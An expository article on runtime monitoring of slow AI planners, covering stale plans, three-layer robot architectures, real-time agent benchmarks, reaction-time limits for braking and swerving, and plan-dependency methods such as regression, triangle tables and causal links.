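# Runtime monitoring of AI planners whose plans may be out of date

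## What is a stale plan, and why pair a slow planner with a fast layer?

Runtime monitoring of plans means checking, while a robot or software agent carries out a plan, whether the plan still fits the world. It is needed because planning a sequence of actions can take seconds or minutes, and in that time people move, doors close and other machines act. Engineers have therefore long paired a slow planner with a fast component that reads the sensors and can act at once.

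The planner, the slow component, reasons about a goal and returns a sequence of actions or subgoals. The reactive layer, the fast component, reads current observations and can act within a fixed short time. Its runtime monitor checks during execution whether the system may keep following the plan. The reactive layer also has one or more fallbacks, which are prepared behaviours, such as braking or landing, that it can start without the planner.

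### A delivery robot and its plan

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might have a planner that receives a camera image of the corridor and returns four steps: go through the door into room B, pick up the parcel, return through the door, and hand the parcel over. The plan works only if the door is open, the parcel is in room B and the recipient is at the hand-over point. Each of these is a plan assumption, a fact about the world that must hold for the remaining steps to work. Once the robot has picked up the parcel, the plan no longer depends on what is in room B, but it still depends on the door being open until the robot has come back through it.

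Two durations determine whether such a plan is still good when the robot uses it. Planning latency is the time from the observation the plan is based on until the plan is ready. Validity time is how long after that observation the plan's assumptions hold. Suppose the camera takes its image at 10:00:00 and the planner returns the plan at 10:00:40, a planning latency of 40 seconds. If a cleaner shuts the door at 10:00:25, the validity time is 25 seconds and the plan is out of date before the robot moves. If the cleaner shuts it at 10:01:30, the robot sets off with a good plan that goes out of date on the way, perhaps while the robot is inside room B. Engineers can measure planning latency in advance, but they can rarely measure validity time in advance because it depends on the cleaner. A plan is fully useful only if planning and execution both finish within the validity time.

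A plan is stale when the observed conditions it was based on have since changed in a way that matters to the plan. This definition is narrower than "a plan that fails", as the delivery robot example shows.

Suppose the door is glass and was shut all along, but the planner took it for an open doorway. The plan was wrong from the start rather than stale, because nothing has changed since the camera image was taken. A monitor that checks only for changes will miss this fault.

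Now suppose the door is open, but a colleague carries the parcel to room C while the robot is on its way. The plan was sound when the planner made it, but moving the parcel made it impossible to carry out. This is the simplest form of staleness, and it usually results in a wasted trip.

A third possibility is that somebody opens a second door, closer to the recipient. Every assumption of the old plan still holds and the robot can still deliver the parcel, but its route is no longer the best. Whether it should switch depends on how much effort a new plan would take, and carrying on may be reasonable.

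Finally, a technician may set up a ladder just inside the open door and climb it. The robot could still fit through the gap and reach the parcel, but the plan is now dangerous. It depends on the doorway being free of people, an assumption the planner may never have recorded. Unlike a missing parcel, this hazard leaves the robot too little time to wait for the planner.

### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, most researchers built mobile robots as a chain of three parts. In this "sense-plan-act" design, as described in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), a sensing system turns raw readings into a model of the world, a planner turns the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carries out the plan. Information flows only from sensing to planning to execution. Carrying out a plan resembles running a computer program, and researchers treated it as the easy part and put nearly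 all their effort into planning and world modelling.

An early rover shows how slow the chain could be. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, Moravec (1980) reported that his camera-guided cart needed 10 to 15 minutes to capture and process images before each short move, which limited it to 3 to 5 metres an hour. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a metre between moves. The program tended to track high-contrast edges, including those of shadows, and used the tracked points to work out how far the cart had travelled. Its position estimate drifted until the map showed the same obstacles twice and a clear path looked blocked. The moving shadows were only part of the problem, because glare had also left the program with too few reliable points. When Moravec later added a prediction of the cart's motion and reran the program on the same pictures, nearly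 all the position errors disappeared. The cart also stood still while it computed, which a car or an aircraft usually cannot do.

Gat names two weaknesses of the design. The world may change during planning in a way that makes the plan invalid, or a step may turn out differently from what the planner predicted, so that the robot carries out the later steps in the wrong situation. If the delivery robot's gripper misses the parcel in room B, a simple execution system still moves on to step three, and the robot drives back through the door and holds out an empty gripper. Gat traces both weaknesses to stored internal state. A plan is a set of predictions about the future, and even the counter that marks the current step implies something about the world ("the parcel is now in the gripper") that nothing in the chain checks.

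*On the Efficient Synthesis of Deliberation and Reaction* (2008), the paper behind the T-REX control system for underwater vehicles, gives a similar account in terms of speed. Planning usually takes up most of each cycle, and the world can change faster than the planner can plan. Once the state in the plan no longer matches the state of the world, the agent may "thrash", meaning it keeps working without making progress.

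One way to deal with a stale plan is to plan again. In *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, Wertheim and Brafman (2025) survey current systems and find that those with sequential planners do this. After each action, the system updates its picture of the world and makes a new plan if the observation is unexpected. This keeps planning simple because the planner can work from one definite state instead of a range of possible ones, but the planner ignores uncertainty and has no reason to seek information. If the planner is slow, each new plan also adds another full planning delay, and a system that checks only after each action can't detect a problem while an action is still under way.

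### Brooks's reactive robots

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem differently. He built complete behaviours in layers, each with its own path from sensors to motors. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and so on up to level 7, which reasons about the behaviour of objects and adjusts plans accordingly. A higher layer takes control by replacing the signals of a lower one, hence the name "subsumption architecture". The lower layers keep running throughout, so if a higher layer is late with its result, the robot still behaves sensibly, at a lower level of competence.

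In level 0, one module watches the sonar readings and halts the robot when something is directly ahead. Another treats every detected object as a repelling force and drives the robot away when the total force grows large. The physical robot hit nothing over several hours, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. With level 2 partly built, the robot detoured around people who stepped in front of it and still reached its goal.

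In the same trials, a sonar error sometimes gave the robot a bad plan by placing its goal on the far side of a wall. The robot then drove up to the wall and sat there, "defeated by the obstacle", until a module that detected idleness started a new scan. The fast layers kept the robot safe, but the only sign of trouble they could detect was that the robot had stopped moving.

The approach did not grow as Brooks had hoped. Gat regards Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans from offices, as its high point and as ambitious for its day, but he found no record that Herbert ever completed the whole task without a fault. A robot that stores almost nothing depends on its current sensor readings, and sonar can miss a smooth wall altogether. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whose 1991 critique Gat quotes, found that very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on context.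 Sonar readings at the doorway of room B, for example, are the same whether the robot is entering or leaving. They also objected that higher layers displace lower ones in subsumption, although "sometimes the low level should override higher levels", for example in an emergency stop.

### Three layers

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at the same compromise. They kept both a planner and a reactive controller and put an executive between them, which turns the plan into a sequence of behaviours and reacts when a behaviour fails. Gat explains why there are three layers by what each one stores.

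| Layer (Gat's term) | What it stores | Limit on computing time | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (deliberator) | Predictions about the future | None | Finds the route and the order of the steps |
| Executive (sequencer) | Memory of the past | Short relative to the pace of change around the robot, so usually no search | Picks the behaviour for the current step, retries it or reports failure |
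| Reactive layer (controller) | As little as possible, and that expires | A fixed bound on each cycle, short enough for stable control | Turns sensor readings into wheel speeds |

"Fast" and "slow" in this scheme are relative to the environment. Gat points out that if the world changed slowly enough, the planner could sit in the controller and the design would revert to sense-plan-act. He adds that designers should write controller routines that always detect their own failures, rather than try to write routines that never fail, which is impossible on real robots.

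Gat's worked example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with a ring of twelve sonars. It was the only entrant to complete the "deliver the coffee" event at a 1993 robot contest. A short safety routine ran in its controller at all times. The routine backed Alfred up after a collision while moving forward, stopped it when an obstacle was close in front, slowed it when an obstacle was further off, and sped it up gradually when the way was clear. Because a single detection could slow the robot but it needed a run of clear readings to regain speed, Alfred was cautious in cluttered places even when the sonar was unreliable. The contest was a mild test of staleness, since Alfred had a complete and accurate map of the maze.

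In a delivery robot with a controller of this kind, an observation can pass from the controller to the executive and then to the planner. For example, the robot is carrying the parcel out of room B when its front sonar returns a very short distance. The controller stops the wheels within the same cycle, before any other part of the system has processed the reading, and reports that its "pass through doorway" behaviour has failed. The executive has a record that the robot came in by this opening, so it waits a few seconds and tries again from a slightly different angle. When the obstacle is still there, the executive sends the planner a single abstract fact, "door shut". The remaining steps of the plan depend on that door, so the planner begins to search for another way out.

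A command takes the opposite path and gains detail at each layer. For example, the planner might return "leave by the side door". The executive translates this into behaviours: follow the left-hand wall until a gap appears, turn, and pass through the doorway. The controller translates "follow the wall" into a stream of wheel speeds, each computed from the latest sonar reading, and its safety routine can cut any of them to zero.

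T-REX was partly a reaction to this design. *On the Efficient Synthesis of Deliberation and Reaction* argues that three layers with three different internal languages are hard to integrate and validate. T-REX instead divides the agent into control loops that share one way of representing plans. Each loop has a latency λ, the longest time it may spend on planning, and a look-ahead π. If planning starts at time τ, the loop plans for the interval from τ + λ to τ + λ + π, so the plan begins when planning is due to end rather than at a time that will already have passed. The loop that controls a quantity sends observations of it to the loops that use it, and those loops send goals back.

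At every tick of the clock, T-REX also fits each loop's plan to the newest observations, even if planning is still under way. If planning has taken longer than λ, or the plan can't be reconciled with the observations, the loop deletes the plan, keeps the observations and plans for its goals again. On an underwater vehicle off Monterey Bay, with one-second ticks, the three loops had latencies of 0, 1 and 60 seconds, and the slowest planned six hours ahead. The fitting step took 120 milliseconds on average and at most 750 on a 367 MHz processor. Checking on every tick is therefore feasible, but these figures don't measure how often the vehicle dropped a plan or whether it was right to do so.

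### Tests that stop the world

Tests of current AI agents often leave out the problem these designs were meant to solve. Many such agents run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that may write out a long chain of reasoning before they choose an action. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, point out that most work on these agents assumes an environment that changes only when the agent acts. The usual test program gives the agent an observation, waits for it to choose an action, and then advances the environment by one step. An agent that takes ten minutes earns the same score as one that makes the same choice in a tenth of a second. Because the environment doesn't change during planning, no plan can go stale while the agent computes it.

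Their own test program advances the environment at a fixed rate and applies a default action, such as "keep going in the same direction", whenever the agent has not responded in time. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They observe that with a long enough interval between steps, the environment becomes the ordinary kind that waits for the agent, which is Gat's point about "fast" and "slow" again. They also note that coding and most computer-use tasks are naturally static, so a paused test may be fair enough for those tasks.

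A planner's score in a paused environment is a misleading forecast of how it will do in one that keeps running. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, an LLM that took about 19 seconds per response, with a much faster model. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games were paused, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.51.

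### Detect, invalidate, override

A runtime monitor has three jobs. First, it detects from the available sensor data that a plan assumption no longer holds or soon won't. Second, it invalidates the plan by marking it as no longer to be followed and stopping its remaining actions, including any already in the motor controller's queue. Third, it overrides the planner when there is no time for a new plan. The fast layer then replaces the planner's action with its own, usually by starting a fallback.

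An event may call for only some of these. If a colleague moves the parcel while the delivery robot is still out in the corridor, the monitor should invalidate the plan, but there is nothing to override, and the robot can wait for a new plan. If a child runs across the doorway, the robot must brake at once, but two seconds later the old plan is still good, and discarding it would require another 40 seconds of planning. The technician on the ladder calls for both, because the robot has to stop now and should not set off again on the same plan.

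## How quickly must a system plan and react for its plans to be of use?

A system with a slow planner has to meet two separate time limits. A plan is useful only if planning latency plus execution time is no longer than the plan's validity time, as with the delivery robot and the door. To keep the system safe, the reactive layer must also detect a danger, switch to a fallback and finish the fallback before harm occurs. If a child runs into the robot's path, the reactive layer may have less than a second to do all of this.

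A system can meet the limit on planning time but miss the limit on reaction time, or the reverse. If a delivery robot brakes promptly but its plans are always stale, it avoids hurting people but doesn't deliver anything. A robot with an instant planner and worn brakes can deliver parcels, but it may not stop in time when somebody steps in front of it. A faster planner helps meet the planning limit, but it doesn't affect reaction time as long as the reactive layer can start the fallback by itself.

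### How long a plan stays valid

The simplest way to estimate the first limit is to treat disruptive changes, those that break at least one plan assumption, as random events with an average rate λ. (T-REX uses λ for latency instead.) In a very short time dt, the chance of no disruptive change is 1 − λ dt. Multiplying these chances over a planning time P gives e^(−λP), the probability that the plan is still valid when the planner returns it.

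Suppose a change arrives every 30 seconds on average (λ = 1/30 per second). A planner that takes 10 seconds then delivers a valid plan 72% of the time, and one that takes 60 seconds does so 14% of the time. The plan must also stay valid while the robot carries it out, so the execution time is added to P. If the robot drives for 20 seconds, the chance that the plan stays valid to the end is 37% with the 10-second planner and 7% with the 60-second one.

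The model also gives the cost of starting again. If the robot finds out only at the end of planning that the plan is stale, and then replans, the average wait for a valid plan is P·e^(λP). That is 14 seconds with the 10-second planner but more than seven minutes with the 60-second one. If a monitor looks for changes during planning and restarts the planner at the first one, the average wait is (e^(λP) − 1)/λ, or 12 seconds and just over three minutes. Monitoring before the plan exists therefore gains little with the fast planner and saves more than half of the wait with the slow one. (Whether to replan at all is a separate decision.)

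All of this assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, that nobody can foresee them, and that each one spoils the plan for good. Real changes tend to come in bursts. Suppose disruptive changes occur in a corridor every 15 seconds on average in busy hours and never in quiet hours, with equal time spent in each. The overall average is still one change per 30 seconds, but the 60-second planner now delivers a valid plan 51% of the time instead of the 14% expected at a constant rate. The 51% figure is also misleading, because the planner always succeeds in quiet hours but only 2% of the time in busy ones.

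The rate of disruptive changes also depends on the plan. A plan with ten assumptions can go stale in more ways than a plan with two, and if the assumptions fail independently, their failure rates add up. Counting temporary changes, such as a child running across the doorway, as disruptive makes the plan look more fragile than it is.

The model is least suitable when changes follow a timetable. If a train leaves at 10:06, a plan to catch it is good until then and useless afterwards, and an average rate of change gives no further information.

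### Planning among moving obstacles

*Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a planner misses the first limit when it knows all the changes in advance. The planner looks for the quickest route across a grid map on which obstacles come and go. It uses safe interval path planning, which stores the intervals during which each location is free and searches for the earliest possible arrival. The tests used three maps from a standard benchmark, with random obstacles added so that each location was free for 10 to 100 seconds at a time and then blocked for a random time. Each map had between 870 and 2,300 problems.

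For each problem, they compared the search's running time with how long the robot could delay leaving before the plan became invalid. The latest safe departure already allows for travel time, so this comparison covers both planning and execution.

| Map | Planning took longer than the plan stayed valid | Plans for every start in the next 100 s ready within 100 s | The same, ready within 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
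| Irregular rooms joined by long hallways | 0.6% | 34.5% | 60.3% |
| Randomly scattered walls | 10.8% | 36.1% | 77.8% |
| Regular grid of rooms | 11.1% | 80.5% | 96.3% |

Some plans in the first column of figures went out of date during searches that took only milliseconds, because a plan lasts only as long as its tightest step allows. If a crossing closes at 15:20 and is one minute's drive away, the latest safe departure is 15:19. A route with forty such steps expires at the earliest of forty deadlines. A planner that looks for the earliest arrival also tends to choose routes that pass through a gap just before it closes.

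Thomas and colleagues chose the density of obstacles to make the searches hard while leaving nearly all the problems solvable, so these percentages are not estimates for a real building or street. Still, a planner that takes seconds or minutes would miss many more of these deadlines than one that takes milliseconds.

Replanning may not help on a crowded map. In the random model, every new attempt has the same chance of success, so one eventually works, but a real search has no such guarantee. Suppose the search takes 8 milliseconds and returns a plan that the robot had to start within 5 milliseconds. The robot searches again from the current time, but the new problem is about as hard as the old one, and the new plan may leave just as little time to start. The robot could repeat this indefinitely without leaving its starting point. Thomas and colleagues infer this danger from the timings.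 Their percentages count single searches that finished too late, and they did not measure how many robots would have stayed stuck.

A robot that doesn't know its plan's latest safe departure time may set off too late and find that a gap on its route has closed only when it is nearly there. A modified version of the search returns this time along with the plan, and its median running time was slightly shorter than the ordinary search's on all three maps. A monitor can then use the departure time to reject an expired plan as soon as the plan arrives.

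To avoid the endless loop, Thomas and colleagues compute the best plan for every possible start time beforehand. Their example is a robot that delivers food and doesn't know when the cook will finish. The fast road takes 10 minutes and the slow road 20, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. If the robot leaves before 3:20, it should take the fast road. Between 3:20 and 3:30, it should take the slow road. From 3:30, it should wait for the train to pass and then take the fast road, and after 3:40 it can take the fast road without waiting. The robot can store these answers while the food is cooking and look up the right one when it leaves.

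RePEAT, a program by Thomas and colleagues, first finds the best plan for the earliest departure. It then works out how long that plan is certain to remain the best, and searches again from the end of that period. Thomas and colleagues prove that the table of answers grows at most in proportion to the number of free intervals on the map. In general road networks, where travel times can vary in more complicated ways, such a table can grow far faster. Looking up a plan takes about a microsecond, so there is almost no planning delay at departure.

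The program still has to do the computing at some point, and the last two columns of the table show how long it took. To be of use on a moving robot, the program must plan the next 100 seconds in less than 100 seconds. It did this for about a third of the problems on two maps and four fifths on the other. The map with hallways was the easiest for ordinary planning but the hardest for RePEAT, possibly because the best route there changed often.

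The method also requires complete knowledge of when each location is and will be free. A railway comes close to this, and Thomas and colleagues describe an application in which each train keeps such a table, based on the other trains' planned movements, and looks up a new route when it is delayed. Planning for every start time prevents a late start from making the plan out of date, but it doesn't handle unexpected changes. If a cleaner unexpectedly shuts the door of room B, every stored plan that uses that door is wrong.

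### Acting before the plan is complete

Other researchers have made the planner's running time part of the planning problem. Each action has a latest start time, after which it expires, and the planner has to consider these deadlines when it divides its computing time. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner with two half-finished plans that each need five more minutes of computing and both expire in six. If the planner divides its time equally, it finishes neither, so it should spend nearly all its time on one of them.

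They then ask what happens if the system may start acting before it has a complete plan. In their example, a traveller has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes, by train or taxi:

- The train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the traveller will also need a 10-minute bus ride, which would make the trip too long. Finishing this plan takes 8 minutes of computing.
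- The taxi takes 2 minutes to call and 20 to drive. Paying takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability, and 10 would be too long. Finishing this plan takes either 4 minutes of computing or 8, also with equal probability.

If the traveller must have a complete plan before setting off, they cannot catch the train, because it leaves two minutes before that plan is ready. The best policy is then to work only on the taxi plan, which succeeds 25% of the time, when both computing and payment are quick.

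If the traveller may leave earlier, the planner should work on the taxi plan for 4 minutes. If it finishes in that time and payment is quick, the traveller calls a taxi. Otherwise, the traveller boards the train and the planner completes the train plan on the way. The taxi succeeds 25% of the time and the train succeeds in 80% of the remaining cases, for a total of 85%. The success rate rises because some of the planning happens during execution, so the total time is less than the sum of planning and execution times.

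Acting before a plan is complete commits the system to its first steps. Once the traveller is on the train, there is no time to go back for a taxi, so a bad first step can rule out every plan that would have worked. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) describes a working planner that faces this risk because it starts acting while it is still searching. Early in a search, its estimates of which partial plan will succeed can be far from the truth. A wrong estimate wastes only a little computing time during search, but acting on it can make the goal unreachable. The planner therefore compares the benefit of acting now with the value of the information it might gain from searching a little longer. Under strong time pressure, it did better than a planner that must finish planning before it acts.

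In one of their examples, a truck is backing towards a car, and the car should move out of the way now and plan its route later. A reactive layer can handle that case with a prepared behaviour. It matters more that the planner acts early on steps that no fallback covers, such as putting a large pot of water on to boil before the menu is settled. In both studies the planner works from known deadlines or estimates of them, so the monitor must still detect unexpected changes.

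### Stopping in time

For a vehicle whose fallback is to brake, the safety limit comes down to distance. Let τ be the reaction time, from the moment an obstacle comes within sensor range to the moment the brakes take effect. At speed v, the vehicle covers vτ metres in that time. It then covers another v²/(2a) metres while braking at a constant deceleration a. Both distances together must fit within the sensing range R:

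vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ R

Solving for v gives a top safe speed of a(√(τ² + 2R/a) − τ). The speeds below assume a sensing range of 30 metres and braking at 6 m/s².

| Reaction time | Top safe speed | Distance covered before braking | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 18.4 m/s (66 km/h) | 1.8 m | 28.2 m |
| 2 s | 10.4 m/s (38 km/h) | 20.9 m | 9.1 m |
| 10 s | 2.9 m/s (11 km/h) | 29.3 m | 0.7 m |

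A vehicle that must wait 10 seconds for its planner before braking travels nearly its full sensing range before it starts to slow down. If a reactive layer can apply the brakes within 0.1 seconds, the same vehicle can go six times as fast with the same planner. Cutting the reaction time further would add very little speed, since the top speed with no delay is 19.0 m/s.

The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still and comes into view at the full 30 metres. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, R is 8 metres, and the top safe speed falls to 9.2 m/s even with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. An obstacle moving towards the vehicle also reduces the distance available for stopping. The formula also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of a delivery robot in a corridor but not of an aeroplane. Where these assumptions hold, the same calculation can be done with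 the current speed and distance to find the latest moment at which the fast layer can start to brake.

### Swerving, and what faster sensing gains

Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that swerves instead of braking. It keeps its forward speed because it has to reach its destination as soon as possible, the obstacles stand still, and its acceleration has an upper limit. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, restate the result as a top speed of

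R / (t + 2√(r/a))

where t is the latency, r the distance the robot has to move sideways, and a its sideways acceleration. The term 2√(r/a) is the time it takes to move that far and come to rest again. Because this time is the same at any forward speed, doubling the sensing range doubles the top speed. A braking vehicle with very quick reactions gains only about 40% from the same improvement, since its braking distance grows with the square of its speed.

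Mandaokar and Rinner put the latencies of three types of camera into the formula, for a drone that can see 2 metres ahead, accelerate at 10 m/s² and has to move 0.8 metres aside. A single camera with a latency of 26 milliseconds allows a top speed of 3.38 m/s, and a stereo pair with 17 milliseconds allows 3.43. An event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of sending whole images, has a latency of 7 milliseconds and allows 3.49. Cutting latency by almost three quarters raises the top speed by only about 3%, because the sidestep alone takes 0.57 seconds. A slow planner would limit speed much more, since the formula gives 0.19 m/s for a latency of 10 seconds.

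Mandaokar and Rinner also extended the analysis to moving obstacles, subtracting the obstacle's speed from the drone's allowed speed, and tested a drone that uses radar to dodge balls. The system took about 14 milliseconds to process a radar frame, a median of 61 milliseconds more to decide to dodge, and about 0.33 seconds to carry out the manoeuvre. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered flights indoors and all 39 free manoeuvres outdoors, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that detection range, accurate estimates of the obstacle's velocity and the drone's agility limit its safe speed more than sensing latency does. That conclusion applies when the layer that reacts to obstacles is already fast. The trials also did not test the system near its limit, because it aimed to react 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision and needed only about 0.4 seconds.

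A system's reaction time can be longer than the time it takes to process one image, because some systems must observe an obstacle several times before they respond to it. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) simulated a drone flying at constant speed towards a pole 6 metres away. One system they tested takes 65 milliseconds per image to build a map and plan a path through it. With perfect depth measurements, it avoided the pole every time at speeds up to 5 m/s. With realistic, noisy measurements, it failed every time at 5 m/s and above, because it needed two or three observations before it added the pole to its map.

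Low latency was not enough either. A reactive system in the same test took only 19 milliseconds, but it had to choose from a small library of manoeuvres. Even with perfect measurements, it did worse above 5 m/s because none of those manoeuvres was sharp enough. Loquercio and colleagues' neural network took 10 milliseconds. With perfect measurements, it avoided the pole every time up to 7 m/s and in 60% of runs at 10 m/s.

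A less accurate detector needs more looks to detect something reliably, but it can still allow a higher speed if each look is quick enough. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), a paper on motion sensing for very small robots, calculates reaction time as the number of looks needed for reliable detection multiplied by the time per look, plus the time the robot takes to respond. With a sensing range of 3.5 metres, a fast network with a detection rate of only 70% allowed a theoretical top speed of about 16 m/s, compared with about 9 m/s for a slower method. Repeated looks help only if a later one can detect what an earlier one missed, and a glass door that is invisible in one image will probably be invisible in the next.

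A longer sensing range gives the system more time to react. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that keeps small aircraft from colliding. It can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger aircraft with vertical take-off at 525 metres. In a head-on encounter, the system has at most 14.35 seconds to react to the drone and 13.12 seconds to react to the larger aircraft, which closes in about twice as fast. A planner that takes 10 seconds would leave only three or four seconds to get out of the way.

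## How can a monitor work out which facts a plan depends on?

The simplest monitor compares the current state of the world with the state the planner started from and raises an alarm at any difference. It catches every change the sensors can detect, but most of them don't affect whether the plan will work. While the delivery robot drives to room B, somebody may switch off the corridor light, push a chair aside or take a coat off a hook, and the robot can still deliver the parcel. If every alarm triggers 40 seconds of planning, a robot in a busy building may spend nearly all its time planning.

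Another simple monitor checks only the preconditions of the next action, which are the facts that must be true for that action to work, so it raises alarms late. Suppose somebody locks the door of room B while the robot is inside picking up the parcel. Picking up a parcel doesn't require an open door, so the monitor raises no alarm until the robot has the parcel and turns to leave. If picking up takes 30 seconds, the planner has lost 30 seconds in which it could have searched for another way out.

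To avoid both faults, the monitor needs to know at each step which facts the whole remaining plan depends on.

### Working back from the goal

Planning researchers find the facts a plan depends on by regression, working backwards from the goal one action at a time. The facts needed before an action are its own preconditions, plus any that later actions need and this action does not supply.

The usual notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built for its mobile robot around 1970. STRIPS describes an action a by three lists: its preconditions PRE(a), the facts it makes true, ADD(a), and the facts it makes false, DEL(a). If ψ is the set of facts needed after the action, then the set needed before it, as Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, write it, is

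R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a), provided that DEL(a) ∩ ψ = ∅

The backslash removes the facts that the action supplies, and the union adds the action's preconditions. The condition at the end means the action must not destroy anything a later step needs. If the robot shut the door of room B behind it in step 1 and no later step reopened it, the regression would be undefined, because the plan could not work from any starting state.

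Muise and colleagues also require ψ to contain everything the action adds. Taken literally, this condition would rule out harmless side effects. For example, handing over the parcel also empties the gripper, and an empty gripper isn't part of the goal. The version in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* by Fritz and McIlraith (2007) doesn't include this condition, and neither do the sets below.

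| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Facts the rest of the plan needs before this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go into room B | Robot in corridor, door open | Robot in B | Robot in corridor | Robot in corridor, door open, parcel in B, gripper empty, recipient at hand-over point |
| 2. Pick up parcel | Robot in B, parcel in B, gripper empty | Robot holds parcel | Parcel in B, gripper empty | Robot in B, parcel in B, gripper empty, door open, recipient at hand-over point |
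| 3. Return through door | Robot in B, door open | Robot in corridor | Robot in B | Robot in B, door open, robot holds parcel, recipient at hand-over point |
| 4. Hand over parcel | Robot in corridor, robot holds parcel, recipient at hand-over point | Recipient has parcel, gripper empty | Robot holds parcel | Robot in corridor, robot holds parcel, recipient at hand-over point |

The last column is filled in from the bottom, starting with the goal, "recipient has parcel". Step 4 makes that fact true, so only the step's three preconditions remain. Step 3 replaces "robot in corridor" with "robot in B" and "door open". Step 2 replaces "robot holds parcel" with the parcel's location and the empty gripper. Step 1 replaces "robot in B" with "robot in corridor".

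If the corridor light goes out, the monitor raises no alarm, because none of the sets contains a fact about the light. If somebody locks the door during step 2, "door open" becomes false. That fact is in the set for step 2, so the monitor raises an alarm at once, even though picking up the parcel would still work. After step 3, "door open" is no longer in the set, so locking the door raises no alarm.

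Ignoring the light is correct only if the action descriptions are complete. If the robot's camera can't find the recipient's hands in the dark, step 4 has a precondition that is missing from its description. Regression returns only facts that appear in the goal or in the description of some action, so it can't supply a precondition that the engineer left out.

A monitor can also use these sets to decide where to resume. Fritz and McIlraith describe one that checks them from the last step to the first and resumes at the latest step whose set holds. If the parcel slips out of the gripper in room B, the set for step 3 fails but the set for step 2 holds, so the robot picks the parcel up again instead of driving off without it. If a colleague brings the parcel out and puts it in the robot's gripper before the robot has gone in, the set for step 4 holds and the robot skips the first three steps.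 They prove that this method continues a plan exactly when some remaining part of it still leads to the goal, provided the action descriptions are right and the monitor knows the current state.

### Triangle tables

The method is much older than this proof. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a program that carried out STRIPS plans on a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera and a push bar. It called the set of facts needed before each step a "kernel". Testing a kernel meant asking a theorem prover about each fact, which was slow, so Fikes arranged the facts in a table that let the program test each one only once per search. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, developed this into the "triangle table". Each row holds what one step needs, and each column holds what an earlier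 step supplied:

| Needed by | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Robot in corridor, door open | | | | |
| Step 2 | Parcel in B, gripper empty | Robot in B | | | |
| Step 3 | Door open | Robot in B | | | |
| Step 4 | Recipient at hand-over point | | Robot holds parcel | Robot in corridor | |
| Goal | | | | | Recipient has parcel |

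The kernel for step 3 is the rectangle formed by the row for step 3 and all the rows below it, in the columns to the left of "From step 3". It contains the same four facts that regression gave. Because neighbouring rectangles overlap, one false fact can rule out several kernels. If the recipient has gone home, the program checks this once and rejects the kernels for steps 1 to 4.

In an example from Fikes, the robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the world contains three mistakes. The model gives the wrong position for box 1, leaves out box 5 and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into box 5, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that box 1 is already next to box 2 and skips the step that would have pushed it there. Finally, it drives to the door, finds it closed and calls the planner.

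"Door open" was in the kernel from the first step, but the monitor raised the alarm only when the robot stood in front of the door. This kind of monitor compares the kernel with the system's model of the world, and the model was wrong about the door. Regression identifies which facts matter, but not whether they are true. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, an account of a later planner, explicitly assumes that new information arrives as ready-made logical facts and leaves aside how to obtain them from sensors. In room B, the delivery robot can turn its camera to the door, but it can't see whether the recipient is still at the hand-over point. Unless another sensor can report this, the monitor has to rely on the last observation, however old it is.

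### Causal links

A causal link records a fact the plan depends on, the step that produces it, and the later step that uses it. The filled cells of a triangle table hold the same information. In the delivery plan, step 2 produces "robot holds parcel" for step 4, so that fact must stay true from when the robot grips the parcel until the hand-over. Facts that are true from the start, such as "door open", are treated as produced by an imaginary step 0 so that the list of links includes them.

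Links can also reveal that a step is no longer needed. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, give the example of a robot that has to collect one object from each of two rooms. Its plan has six steps: for each object, it moves to the room, prepares the object and grasps it. After the first step, somebody hands the robot the second object. The last grasp no longer produces anything the plan needs, so the program deletes it. No remaining step then needs the second object to be prepared or the robot to move to the second room, so the program deletes those two steps as well. This leaves two of the five steps that the robot had still to carry out, and the program has not called the planner.

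Borrajo and Veloso compared this method with a system that planned again after every unexpected change. Their method took less time overall but sometimes executed slightly more actions. With 40 objects and a 10% chance of a helpful event at each step, it executed 110 actions, while the replanning system executed 103. Deleting steps from an old plan can't produce a better route that the old plan never used.

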